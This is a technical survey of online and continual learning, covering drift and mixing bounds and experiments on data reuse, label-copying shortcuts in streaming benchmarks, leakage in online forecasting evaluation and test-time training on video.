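With h = 0.1 and r = 1, the loss on an item is 1.053 before the update and 0.853 after it, a gap of 0.2. The loss after the update is below 1, the lowest expected loss any predictor could have on a new item, so the estimate has absorbed part of the seen item's noise. The gap stays at 0.2 from the hundredth item to the billionth.

The gap is smaller on older items. For an item that arrived k steps before the latest one, it is 2h(1 − h)ᵏr, which is 0.07 for k = 10 and 0.001 for k = 50. The average gap over the whole history is therefore almost zero, as it is for the learner that repeats the last label.

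The estimate m is a weighted average of past items, with weight h on the latest, h(1 − h) on the one before, and so on. Factories use the same average to detect when a process has gone off target, and Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives its variance, which approaches rh/(2 − h) as items accumulate. A plain average of n items has variance r/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

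n = (2 − h)/h

The equivalent sample size is 1 at h = 1, 19 at h = 0.1 and 199 at h = 0.01. With h = 0.1, the variance is within 1% of its final value after 22 items. A learner that has processed a million items at this rate estimates the level as precisely as a plain average of 19 items. About 14% of the weight in its estimate lies on items older than the last 19.

A large model's effective sample size varies by direction in weight space. In linear regression with a constant learning rate η, the average error of the weights along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so ηλ corresponds to h. In the earlier example with 100 strong directions and a million weak ones, the effective sample size is roughly 2,400 items along a strong direction and 24 million along a weak one, so the model adapts quickly along the strong directions and hardly at all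 along the weak ones.

### When the learning rate falls as 1/t

A learner that sets h to 1/t at step t averages everything it has seen, as the majority rule does. On an unchanging source, its excess is r/t and its gap is 2r/t, so both approach zero as the stream grows. This case best fits the claim that a single-pass learner has nothing to overfit.

The same schedule fails under drift. The excess becomes r/t plus roughly qt/3, because an item's distance from the current level grows with its age. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, the running average has its lowest excess, 0.12, after about 17 items. After about 300 items it does no better than repeating the last item, and after 1,000 its excess is 3.3.

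Ordinary regret can be low despite a failure of this kind, because it compares the learner with the best *fixed* model. On the stream whose usual labels switch after 1,000 items of each type, the majority learner errs on about 20% of items before the switch and 80% of the next 1,000 of each type, or 50% overall. Any fixed rule also errs on 50% overall, so the learner's regret is about zero. Over the second half alone, its regret is about 60 errors per 100 items.

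*Convergence Analyses of Online ADAM Algorithm in Convex Setting* (2019) proposes regret over a rolling window, which compares the learner with the best fixed model on every stretch of p consecutive items. It argues that a diminishing learning rate does not work on an endless stream. For convex losses, it proves that a constant or adaptive rate keeps the regret over each window to order √p. The same holds for a two-layer neural network if its starting weights are close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Regret per item is then of order 1/√p, regardless of the stream's length. The window should not be too short, since the best model in hindsight for a handful of items fits their noise and is an unfair standard.

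### The best window for a general learner

The same trade-off governs learners far more complex than a single average. Suppose that a learner fits the w most recent items and ignores the rest. Let d be the VC dimension of its set of rules, and let D be the most that the probability of any event can change from one step to the next. Up to constant factors, its excess error is at most

√(d/w) + wD

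The first term, √(d/w), is the error from estimating with only w items. The second, wD, is the most the distribution can have changed over w steps. Their sum is smallest at w = (d/(4D²))^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 × (dD)^(1/3).

With d = 100, D = 0.000001 and all constants set to 1, the best window is about 29,000 items. The estimation term is then 0.058 and the drift term 0.029, for a total bound of about 0.088. This bound is the same for a stream of a million items as for one of a trillion. Because it scales with the cube root of D, halving it takes an eightfold reduction in drift. A learner that used the last million items would get no useful guarantee, because wD would be 1.

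Reducing what the learner has to relearn lowers the bound in the same way as reducing the drift. If most of a model's knowledge stays valid and only a part with d = 1 needs to track the source, the bound falls from 0.088 to 0.019. This is one argument for updating only a small part of a pretrained model, provided the rest doesn't need to change.

### How the drift bounds developed

Early work asked how fast a source can drift while a learner keeps its error below a target ε. *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (Helmbold and Long, 1991) studies a changing rule with noise-free labels. It shows that, for two classes of geometric rules, no algorithm can tolerate movement faster than a constant times ε²/d per step. It also gives a general method that nearly reaches this limit but requires heavy computation, and a second method that tolerates movement of order ε³/d, up to a logarithmic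 factor. The second is efficient whenever the learner can efficiently find a rule with nearly the fewest errors on a given sample. *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) extends these results and includes a faster randomised method whose tolerance falls as 1/d² instead of 1/d.

A learner that can tolerate drift of ε²/d has an error of about √(dD) under drift D, while a tolerance of ε³/d gives the cube-root rate. The rates differ because of noise. When some rule labels every item correctly, the estimation error falls as d/w instead of √(d/w), so a learner can use a shorter window. In the example with d = 100 and D = 0.000001, the best window shrinks to 10,000 items and the error bound falls to 0.02.

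In 1992, Bartlett introduced the assumption that the distribution changes by at most a known amount per step. Barve and Long showed that the cube-root rate is the best possible for arbitrary noise, and Long proved a matching upper bound in 1998. For a moving rule with clean labels, *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) credits Long with the sharpest general result, which removes a logarithmic factor from Helmbold and Long's. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) replaced the change in probabilities with the discrepancy, which measures how much a change in the source alters the losses of the rules under consideration. A shift that affects no rule's error therefore has zero discrepancy.

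Labels that flip at random are less harmful than arbitrary noise. Ma and colleagues consider labels that are wrong independently of one another, each with probability at most, say, 1/3. The best possible excess error then grows with the square root of the drift D, as it does for clean labels, but the method that achieves this needs an impractical amount of computation. For linear classifiers with a margin (a minimum distance between the items and the boundary), they give an efficient algorithm whose error grows with the cube root of the drift. They also prove, under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that no efficient algorithm can improve on this dependence. Their algorithm works in blocks of D^(−2/3) items, up to a logarithmic factor. In each block it restarts from the same initial weights, trains on the first half, and uses the second half to choose the best model reached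 during training.

### Choosing the window from the data

All the classical methods need to know D in advance, which real learners rarely do. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solved this problem, which Hanneke and Yang had posed in 2019. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest item. At each step, it finds the largest difference, over all rules in the set, between a rule's average loss on the latest w items and its average loss on the latest 2w. If that difference is small enough to be sampling noise, it doubles the window, and otherwise it stops. It never estimates the drift, yet its error is within a constant factor of the bound at the best window.

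The adaptive method gains most when the worst-case drift rate overstates how far the source moves over time. If the source does not change at all, a learner that assumes drift D still uses only its fixed window and keeps the cube-root error, whereas the adaptive learner uses all the data and its error falls towards zero. Mazzetto and Upfal also construct a source in which two tiny intervals of inputs switch labels back and forth, so that it changes by D at every step but is never further than D from its current state. A fixed-window method gets an error of order D^(1/3) on this source, and theirs gets D plus a term that vanishes as the stream gets longer. They also prove that for any algorithm and any allowed pattern of drift, some source forces an error of the same order as their guarantee, with probability at least 1/8.

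However, the proof multiplies the estimation error by 21, so with d = 100 and the other constants set to 1, the guarantee is uninformative until the window exceeds about 44,000 items. The algorithm must also find the rule with the fewest errors on a relabelled sample, which is computationally hard for many sets of rules.

Later methods reduce these drawbacks. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates the frequencies of distinct items, such as words, and computes the estimation error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. Its bound can be tighter when the distribution is simple. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, by Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), does not use windows. It applies a wavelet transform, which in its simplest form records the differences between averages of neighbouring blocks at every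 scale. It then sets the small differences to zero as probable noise and reverses the transform to estimate the current value. Where the source has been steady, this amounts to averaging over a long stretch. Other wavelets can follow a smooth trend that would require a short window.

Baby and colleagues match Mazzetto and Upfal's rate with one training run instead of about log n, where n is the number of items. In their experiments, the method also had smaller errors than earlier methods when it used wavelets suited to trends. But the error their theorem guarantees is the ideal error multiplied by a factor that grows with log n. For a million items at 95% confidence, this factor is almost 300.

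### Items that depend on one another

Drift bounds of this kind let the source change but still assume that items are independent. A stream can violate this assumption even if its long-run frequencies never change, because each item may resemble its neighbours.

A process is mixing if the dependence between its items fades as they get farther apart. The mixing coefficient φ(k) compares the distribution of the item k steps ahead, given everything known up to now, with the long-run distribution. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, over all events and histories. The process mixes if φ(k) approaches zero as k grows. Independent items from one source have φ(k) = 0 for every k of at least 1. Another version, β(k), averages over histories instead of taking the worst case.

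Agarwal and Duchi (2011), in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data*, use a small example to show that low regret does not guarantee a good final weight when items depend on earlier ones. Each item is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − p the source repeats the previous item, and otherwise it tosses a fair coin. The learner chooses a weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is w times the item. The two values are equally common in the long run, so every fixed w has an expected loss of zero. A learner that always sets w to the opposite of the last item has an average next-step loss of −(1 − p), or −0.9 when p is 0.1. Its regret is negative and far better than the bounds require, yet its final weight is no better than any other on a fresh item from the long-run source. As on the opponent's stream, the next-step loss is accurate for the items already seen but does not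 predict the loss on other data.

Agarwal and Duchi add one condition that restores the guarantee: the learner must be stable, meaning that its weights change little from step to step. Their proof scores the weights at step t on the item τ steps later, which is almost a fresh draw if τ is large enough. The program actually recorded the loss on item t, so the proof also needs the weights to be nearly the same at both times. For convex losses between 0 and 1, the averaged weights then have an excess loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, of at most roughly

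regret per item + τ × average weight change per step + 2√(2τ ln(τ/δ)/n) + φ(τ)

where n is the number of items, the weight change is a fraction of the largest distance allowed between two settings of the weights, and τ can take whatever value makes the total smallest. The third term shows that n correlated items count for about n/τ independent ones.

In the example with p = 0.1, φ(k) is 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. If dependence fades at this rate, the stream has a million items, the confidence level is 95%, and weight changes shrink as 1/√t, the best τ is about 35. The terms other than regret then add up to about 0.14, compared with 0.005 for independent items. The penalty for dependence matters less as the stream grows, and when dependence fades exponentially, the convergence rate matches the independent case up to logarithmic factors.

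A learner with a constant learning rate does not get this improvement. If its weights move by 0.001 of their allowed range at every step and τ is 35, the second term stays at about 0.034 however many items arrive. The learner that reverses the last item moves much further, so the bound is too loose to be useful for it. A learner that keeps its learning rate high to follow drift therefore loses the stability that protects it from correlation.

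Chatterjee and colleagues removed the stability condition from the learner of interest. Their proof compares it with a second, artificial online learner that is stable by construction. Their bound therefore covers any training method on mixing data, with a margin of order 1/√n plus the artificial learner's regret per item. A concurrent paper by Abélès and colleagues drops the stability condition altogether by delaying when the artificial learner sees its losses, but it assumes a stronger form of mixing. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that all results of this type are hard to apply, because there is no practical way to measure how fast a process mixes, or even to tell whether it does, unless it is already known to have a special structure, such as a Markov chain's.

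### Weighting the past by relevance

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, assume neither stationarity nor mixing. They note that common models violate these assumptions, since a Markov chain is stationary only if it starts in equilibrium, and processes with long memory may mix arbitrarily slowly or not at all. Their target is the expected loss on the next item given the observed history, which is what matters to someone using a live model.

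The learner may give each past item any weight. With high probability, and up to a small approximation term, the expected loss on the next item is at most the sum of three quantities:

weighted loss on past items + discrepancy + M√(2 ln(N/δ)/n)

M is the largest possible loss, N measures how many different behaviours the set of models can show on data of this kind, and n is the effective sample size, one over the sum of the squared weights. With exponentially decaying weights, n is again (2 − h)/h. The discrepancy is the largest amount, over all models in the set, by which the expected loss on the next item exceeds the weighted average of the expected losses on past items. The discrepancy is zero for independent data from one source, but it may never vanish if the source drifts. More data therefore need not improve the bound, which agrees with Barve and Long's lower bound.

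In one example, a marker moves around a ring of positions, one step back with probability p and one step forward otherwise. The distribution of its position changes over time, so the series isn't stationary. But if each model predicts a fixed blend of the two neighbouring positions, its expected loss is the same everywhere on the ring, so the discrepancy is zero and the learner can use the whole history. If p varies by position, weighting all past data equally generally gives a positive discrepancy. Using only the past moments when the marker was at its current position brings the discrepancy back to zero. Recency is therefore only one guide to relevance, and in a seasonal series, data from last December may be more useful than data from last week.

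Kuznetsov and Mohri also show that real dependence can be much milder than the worst case. In one example, each item in a stream of 0s and 1s equals the previous one with probability 2/3, and the learner uses a set of threshold rules that an opponent can defeat at every step. The average count of behaviours N is 2 on this stream, while the worst-case count over all streams of length T is at least 2ᵀ. The discrepancy is harder to handle because it involves the distribution of an item that has not yet arrived, and estimating it from data requires additional assumptions.

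### What a live text stream would break

None of these results applies directly to a language model that learns from live text. Drift bounds require independent items and small changes, and consecutive words satisfy neither condition. When a legal contract follows a cookbook, the distribution of the next word changes almost completely in one step, so D is close to 1 and no window gives a useful bound. Resetting the weights at such boundaries is one remedy. Treating each document as one item helps if documents from many places arrive in shuffled order, but a stream that covers one site at a time still changes abruptly between sites, and articles about the same event are not independent.

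Mixing is also hard to justify, because a name from the first chapter of a novel can still determine words hundreds of pages later, and language has no fixed long-run distribution, since new names and events keep entering it. If people reply to the model's output, the next items also depend on its weights, whereas the drift bounds assume that the distributions don't depend on the model. Kuznetsov and Mohri's framework covers more of these cases because it conditions on the actual history, but its bounds include a discrepancy that nobody knows how to estimate for a large network on open-ended text.

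Even if the assumptions held, the bounds would be too loose to use. A large network's VC dimension, d, is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. If d is a billion and the constants are 1, bringing the window bound down to 0.1 requires a window of about 225 billion items and a drift of at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per step. The bound of Chatterjee and colleagues replaces the VC dimension with a measure of how far the trained weights depart from a distribution fixed before training, divided by √n. For this bound to be useful with a million documents, that departure would have to stay well below 1,000 nats, or about 1,400 bits, which is the size of 45 weights stored at 32 bits each. Agarwal and Duchi's result does not depend on such measures but requires convex losses, which networks do not have.

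Large networks still face the trade-off, even though the upper bounds are loose. The mean-tracking learner has only one adjustable number and ideal noise, yet it cannot get its excess below 0.105. A network has the same two sources of excess, but their size depends on how much of its behaviour has to change and how fast, and can only be determined by measurement.

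## Experiments on reused and correlated data

The theoretical bounds are too loose to show how much worse a large network performs when it trains on the same items repeatedly or on a stream whose neighbouring items are similar. Researchers have measured both effects, and the best experiments change one property of the data while keeping the network and the number of updates the same.

### Fresh images against reused images

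Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, trained pairs of image classifiers in which both networks had the same architecture, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of updates. One made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other made a single pass over 5 million. The single-pass network is an online learner on an i.i.d. stream, where the claim that there is nothing to overfit should hold best.

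Because few sources offer 5 million labelled images, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 6 million synthetic ones from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They labelled these with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. A network trained on 50,000 of the synthetic images classified 91.2% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 96.8% for the same design trained on real images.

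The experiments compared the networks on soft error, which is one minus the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Training of each pair stopped once the multi-pass network's error on its own training images fell below 1%. The two networks in a pair ended with similar soft error on new images, although the multi-pass network could do far better on its training images than on new ones. This held for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. In a test on 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two networks in a pair were often within 3% of each other.

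A test in which networks learned to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs gave similar results. One network made 120 passes over 10,000 photographs. The other approximated training on fresh data by making fewer than eight passes over 155,000 photographs, with random cropping and flipping to make each repeat look different.

This is the strongest experimental support for the claim, because it covers realistic networks that the theorems do not. But it also suggests that the claim matters less than it seems to. Reusing data hurt the networks only slightly on this measure, so a single pass over fresh data prevented little harm.

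The better networks were those that learned faster from fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network of 6.6 million weights with a fully connected one of 1.17 billion, which can represent everything the smaller network can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network was much more accurate on new images. It also learned much faster from a stream of fresh images, where each network's final error was nearly the same as with reuse. This suggests judging an online learner by its excess loss rather than its generalisation gap, since a slow learner can have no gap and still predict badly.

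The two networks matched closely in soft error, but their logarithmic loss on new images diverged drastically. The multi-pass network's weights kept growing, which pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while the single-pass network's probabilities stayed less extreme. Aitchison describes the same overconfidence for repeated text, and language models train on this same loss. The close match in soft error is therefore weak evidence that a language model could reuse its stream with so little harm.

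Soft error can also hide overfitting to noisy labels. In the earlier example, where 20% of labels are flipped, a network that has memorised noisy labels tends to answer new inputs with the usual label 80% of the time and the other label 20% of the time. It errs 32% of the time, like the learner that repeats the last label. A network trained on fresh data can learn to give the usual label a probability of 80%. If it always answers with the likelier label, it errs only 20% of the time, but its soft error is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is also 32%. Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft error partly because they wanted a difference that disappears as networks and data sets grow, but a study of overfitting needs to measure the 12-point gap that soft error hides.

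The match between learners with fresh and reused data was also worse with fewer images and without random cropping and flipping. In a linear regression with 1,000 inputs, the learner with fresh data did much better than the one that reused the same 20 examples. None of the experiments involved text or a changing data source.

*Online Learning from Finite Training Sets* (Sollich and Barber, 1996) gave an early theoretical hint of this result. It analysed a large linear network that learns one item at a time from a limited set, and found that with the best learning rate the network generalises essentially as well as one trained on the whole set at once. In *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021), Ghosh, Mei and Yu proved a version of the Deep Bootstrap result for kernel regression, a simpler relative of neural networks. During a middle stage of training,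 the learners with fresh and with reused data have similar errors on new items, although the learner that reuses data has a much lower error on the items it trained on. Later, the learner with fresh data has the lower error on new items. They also built an example in which the faster learner does not generalise better, so learning speed on a stream does not always predict generalisation. The earlier experiments on repeated text fit the same broad pattern, in which reusing data does little harm early in training and more harm later.

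### Click models that fail on the second pass

In some models, the harm from reusing training data appears suddenly. In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied models that estimate how likely a person is to click on an advert. They trained on about 10 million examples sampled from one day of Alibaba's advertising data and tested on a sample from the next day. Each example has seven features, such as the person's age group, the identity of the item on offer and the items the person clicked on before. The model learns a vector of eight numbers for each distinct value, or ID, of each feature. A small three-layer network turns an example's vectors into a click probability.

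The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC on the next day's data rose throughout the first pass, then dropped sharply as the second pass began. In Alibaba's full production model, it dropped again at the start of each later pass. The sudden drop also appeared on two public data sets, from Amazon and the shopping site Taobao. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually train for hundreds of passes and overfit gradually.

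Zhang and colleagues then varied one part of the set-up at a time. Changing the number of layers, their width, the activation function or the batch size made no clear difference, and neither did weight decay or dropout, two standard methods for reducing overfitting. Even a model with a single number per ID showed the drop, but a logistic regression, which has about as many weights and no network on top, overfitted only slightly. Optimisers that learn quickly made the problem worse. A very small learning rate lessened or removed it, but the model predicted worse overall.

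Rare IDs were essential to the overfitting. The training data contain 22 million distinct IDs, more than two for every example. On average, each value of the gender feature occurs more than 3 million times, while each item ID occurs 11 times. The rarer half of all IDs account for only 2.5% of occurrences. Merging rare IDs shrank the drop, and removing item IDs and click histories eliminated it. In both cases the model predicted worse than one trained for a single pass on all the features, so the IDs that make overfitting possible also carry much of the useful information.

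Their explanation depends on when the network sees each item's vector. Suppose an item occurs three times in the data. During the first pass, its vector reflects only earlier examples, so the upper layers learn how much to rely on a vector that doesn't yet contain information about the outcome they are predicting. In the second pass, the vector already contains some of that information. The upper layers can then lower their loss by relying much more on the vectors of rare items, but this makes their predictions worse on new data.

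Several measurements support this account. Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a simple classifier could separate clicked from unclicked examples using only the vectors. At the start of the second pass, separation suddenly became easier on the training data, but only for item IDs and click histories. It did not change on the test data. The upper layers' weights also began to change much faster then. When the researchers froze the upper layers after the first pass and trained only the vectors, the performance drop was smaller. When they trained only the upper layers, the drop returned.

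In Nikolaou's terms, a single pass stores a great deal about individual clicks in the vectors, and the damage comes when the upper layers learn to express it. The result supports the claim, since a model with more IDs than examples got through its first pass safely, but it also shows how much that safety depends on making only one pass. An online learner that takes several steps on each batch, or replays old examples, gives its upper layers the same opportunity to rely on answers already stored in the vectors.

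Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate in the second pass, or training only part of the model, brought no significant gain over stopping after one pass. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, tested a remedy that follows more directly from the explanation Zhang and colleagues gave. It resets all the vectors to new starting values before each pass but keeps the trained upper layers. The upper layers then receive vectors that have not yet been fitted to the outcomes, as they did in the first pass. With this change, several passes gave better results than one on public data sets, so rare features do not always prevent data from being reused.

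Resets also help agents that learn by trial and error, which often train many times on each stored experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues made 100,000 updates to an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot, using only its first 100 steps of experience. The agent then failed to learn the task even after hundreds of thousands of further steps. In another experiment, a new agent learned well from data that a struggling agent had collected, which suggests that the problem was in the struggling agent's weights. Resetting part of the network at regular intervals, or all of it for small networks, while keeping the stored experience improved results on video games and simulated robots. New data alone may therefore fail to repair a model that has overfitted its earliest items, which is the exception Aitchison made for models that start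 out overfitted.

### Single-pass learners that learn too little

The click models did best with one pass because they learned most of what they needed in it, but many networks learn too little in one pass. *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues, reports an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in which every class was equally likely at every moment. A network that started from random weights and made one pass over this stream had an accuracy below 10%. Forgetting could not be the cause, because the distribution of the data did not change.

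The researchers then added methods common in this field, such as replaying stored examples or training the network to match another model's outputs. These raised accuracy from about 10% to about 20% but took more computing time. On CIFAR-10, using that extra time for more plain updates on the same data worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. Starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, helped much more.

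These results are compatible with the Deep Bootstrap experiments, in which the single-pass network saw 5 million images and made about 39,000 updates, as many as the network that reused 50,000 images. A single pass over 50,000 images with the same batch size allows only about 390 updates. A network trained that briefly has almost no generalisation gap but a very large excess loss, so the fact that it doesn't overfit is poor evidence that it works. If new items are scarce, training on each one several times can reduce that loss. If they arrive faster than the model can train, extra steps on each item make the model skip more of the others.

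Wang and colleagues also tested a network with pretrained weights on a stream whose classes arrive in blocks of two. Before trucks arrived, the network labelled 95% of cars correctly. After training on the block of trucks and ships, it labelled almost every car a truck. A second classifier, which compared the network's internal features with a running average for each class, still recognised 97% of cars, although it also mislabelled 63% of trucks as cars. Much of what the network had learned about cars remained in its features, but the final layer no longer used it. Next-step accuracy could still be very high on such a stream, because for long stretches the next item can have only one of two labels.

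### Scoring well by copying recent labels

Natural streams contain milder versions of the same pattern. Someone who visits a cathedral may upload several photographs of it in a row, so the label of one photograph helps predict the next. Suppose a stream has ten labels, and each item repeats the previous label half the time and otherwise gets a random one. A learner that always predicts the previous label is right 55% of the time without using the content of any item.

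*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* tested this shortcut on two large benchmarks that order images by time. One contains 460,000 Wikimedia Commons photographs of 10,788 landmarks. A classifier that ignored the images and repeated the last label scored 50%, while random guessing scored 0.01%. The other contains 39 million Flickr photographs, and the task is to choose which of about 700 regions each one comes from. Predicting the most common of the last ten labels scored 17%, compared with 2% for the paper's random baseline.

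Networks can use the shortcut too. The researchers deliberately built one that does by taking an image network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures and training only its last layer, always on the most recent images, with one update per incoming batch. This is close to the plain predict-then-update loop. On the landmarks, its next-step accuracy was 82%, more than 30 points above the best earlier method they compared. The final model was right on only 5% of held-out images from the whole period of the stream. Full training on images drawn evenly from the entire past reached only 34% next-step accuracy, but 42% on the held-out images.

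To remove the advantage of copying, the researchers proposed *near-future accuracy*. They test the model on an item that arrives S steps after the next one, and choose the smallest S at which the classifier that ignores images does no better than chance. In the example with ten labels, copying is right 55% of the time on the next item and 10.1% on the item nine steps later, where random guessing gets 10%. S was 256 for the landmarks and 16,384 for the Flickr photographs. They keep S small because a longer delay would also mix in the effects of drift.

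On this test, the networks that trained only on the latest landmark images lost about 70 points, while those that sampled from the whole past scored about the same as before. The ranking of the methods reversed, and methods that retained more old knowledge also did better on new items. With enough computing time for ten updates per batch, the best method on landmarks came from research on preventing forgetting and reached 38%. With one update per batch, the best was a nearest-neighbour classifier that stored examples and trained no deep network, which reached 29%.

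In these cases of one-pass learning, next-step loss is low and loss on later data is high. If a service has to label the next photograph, and users give it the correct label for each one before the next arrives, copying recent labels is useful and near-future accuracy will underestimate its usefulness. The next-step score is misleading when researchers use it to measure how well the model recognises landmarks, or when the correct labels arrive later than the benchmark assumes.

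### Forecasts scored on answers the model has seen

When a model forecasts several steps ahead, its feedback is unavoidably delayed. If it predicts electricity demand for the next 48 hours, nobody can score the whole forecast, and the model cannot learn from the whole result, until those 48 hours have passed. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025) found in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* that a widely used way of testing online forecasters ignored this delay. They traced this practice through several published methods, including FSNet, the subject of *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022).

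Suppose a model forecasts four hours at a time. Under the old procedure, when the value for hour 11 arrives, the program scores the forecast for hours 8 to 11 and updates the model on those four values. The model then forecasts hours 9 to 12, and the program scores all four when hour 12 arrives. But the model has just trained on hours 9, 10 and 11, so only hour 12 is a real test. With a 48-hour horizon, the model has already trained on 47 of the 48 values. The problem does not arise with a one-step horizon, where the procedure is the ordinary predict-then-update loop.

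Scoring a learner on items it has already learned from can make its error look too low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant level, the mean-tracking learner had an average squared error of 1.053 on a new item. If a program also scores it on the three latest items it learned from, the average over all four falls to about 0.92, which is lower than any forecaster could achieve on new items alone.

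Lau and colleagues removed the leak by updating on a forecast only after every value it predicted had been observed. The models they tested included DLinear (a simple linear forecaster), FSNet (a convolutional network) and PatchTST (a transformer). Each trained on the first 20% of a data set and then forecast the last 75%, either frozen or with updates. The table gives the average squared error 48 steps ahead, where lower is better. ETTh2 contains hourly readings of an electricity transformer's oil temperature and load, and Traffic contains measurements of how full the roads around San Francisco are.

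| Model and data | Frozen | Updated, leak removed | Lau and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, ETTh2 | 3.39 | 6.25 | 3.08 |
| FSNet, ETTh2 | 23 | 5.36 | 5.32 |
| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 6.57 | 5.72 | 4.47 |
| DLinear, Traffic | 0.77 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| FSNet, Traffic | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| PatchTST, Traffic | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Without the leak, plain updating nearly doubled the linear model's error on both data sets. It helped the two larger models, but their frozen versions were poor, and on ETTh2 neither updated model matched the frozen linear model. With updating, the average one-step-ahead error on Traffic over five runs was about 10¹⁵ for DLinear and 10¹⁸ for FSNet, so at least one run of each must have diverged. *Act Now* (2024) similarly concluded that online updates may make forecasts worse once the leak is removed. Any gain that earlier work reported for longer horizons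 under the old procedure mixes real adaptation with the effect of having seen the answers, though the experiments do not show that every published gain came from leakage.

Lau and colleagues propose a method that trains on recent data more than once. It keeps the most recent complete examples in a buffer and, at each step, updates on 32 drawn at random. One new example enters the buffer per step, so the model trains on each about 32 times on average. A small second network learns from the latest value immediately, using the main model's forecasts in place of values that have not yet arrived. Most of the improvement came from the buffer. For the linear model on ETTh2, the error was 3.26 with the buffer alone and 3.08 with both the buffer and the second network.

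Reuse helped here but hurt the click models. This is probably because averaging over 32 examples makes each update less noisy, and because these series have no rare IDs whose vectors can store individual answers. The effect of buffer size matched drift theory. Errors fell quickly as the buffer grew to about 300 examples and changed little after that, and the researchers warn that a very large buffer can do harm by including outdated data.

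The gains over a good frozen model were modest, about 9% for DLinear on ETTh2, and there were exceptions. On an electricity consumption data set, one frozen transformer forecast better than its updated version at all three horizons. Newer methods try to adapt before the outcomes are known. According to *Unmix Drift* (2026), one of them, PROCEED, compares the current input with the latest period for which all outcomes are known and uses the difference to adjust the weights.

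### Video, where recent frames beat the whole recording

Training on the latest data can also be the right policy. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a model trained on still photographs to outline and label objects, and let it adapt as it processed a video. For each frame, the program hides 80% of the image and trains the model to reconstruct the hidden parts. The model then labels the objects in the full frame. The two tasks share most of the network, so learning one can improve the other. The model never receives the correct answers, so it cannot copy recent labels, which was the shortcut in the photograph benchmarks.

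In the main method, the model takes one training step per frame on a sample from the latest 16 frames, which cover 1.6 seconds, and carries its weights over to the next frame. The researchers compared it with a frozen model, a model that trains only on the current frame and then resets, and a model that trains on the whole video in shuffled order before labelling any of it. They stopped this last model's training when its test score was best, which gave it an unfair advantage. The scores below are for two kinds of labelling on three five-minute videos of everyday scenes and one kind on a set of driving videos. Higher scores are better.

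| Training during the video | Everyday scenes, individual objects | Everyday scenes, objects and background | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 13.9 | 52.5 |
| Current frame only, then reset | 35.4 | 20.1 | 52.5 |
| Whole video, shuffled | 33.6 | 19.6 | 51.2 |
| Recent frames, weights carried over | 37.6 | 21.7 | 54.3 |

Training on recent frames beat training on the whole video on every measure, even though the whole video includes future frames. On the everyday scenes, most of the gain came from training on the current frame alone, and memory of earlier frames added only about two points. On the driving videos, training on the current frame alone gave no gain, and the improvement depended on memory of earlier frames.

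Wang and colleagues explain the advantage of recent frames by the same kind of trade-off as in tracking a moving mean. With a window of k frames, the error from noise (variance) falls as 1/k, while the error from using older frames (bias) grows as k² times the square of the change between frames. The best window is therefore shorter when the video changes faster. If consecutive frames differ eight times as much, the best window is a quarter as long. For example, when the camera is in a lecture hall, training on a frame from a second ago helps the model label the current one, but training on a frame from before the camera entered the hall makes the label less accurate.

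Two further experiments fit this explanation. The method performed worse with very short and very long windows than with intermediate ones. It also did worse than the frozen model when the researchers shuffled the frames of each driving video, which keeps the contents the same but makes neighbouring frames unrelated. Its advantage therefore came from the similarity between neighbours, the same property that let the photograph classifiers score well without recognising anything.

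The theorem behind the explanation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the best weights and that, on average, the updates from reconstruction point in the right direction for labelling. The theorem gives the shape of the trade-off, and the researchers chose the 16-frame window by testing on driving videos. A different window would have worked better on the everyday scenes, but they did not tune it on their test videos. The method is also slow on long recordings. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) reports that training on a sliding window can take up to eight hours for a two-hour video, partly because the model trains even when consecutive frames are identical.

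The scores also cover only the current frame, and the model returns to its original weights at the start of each video. A model that has adapted to the lecture hall might label the street outside worse than it did ten minutes earlier, but this test would show that only if the camera went back outside.

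## Language models that update their weights while they read

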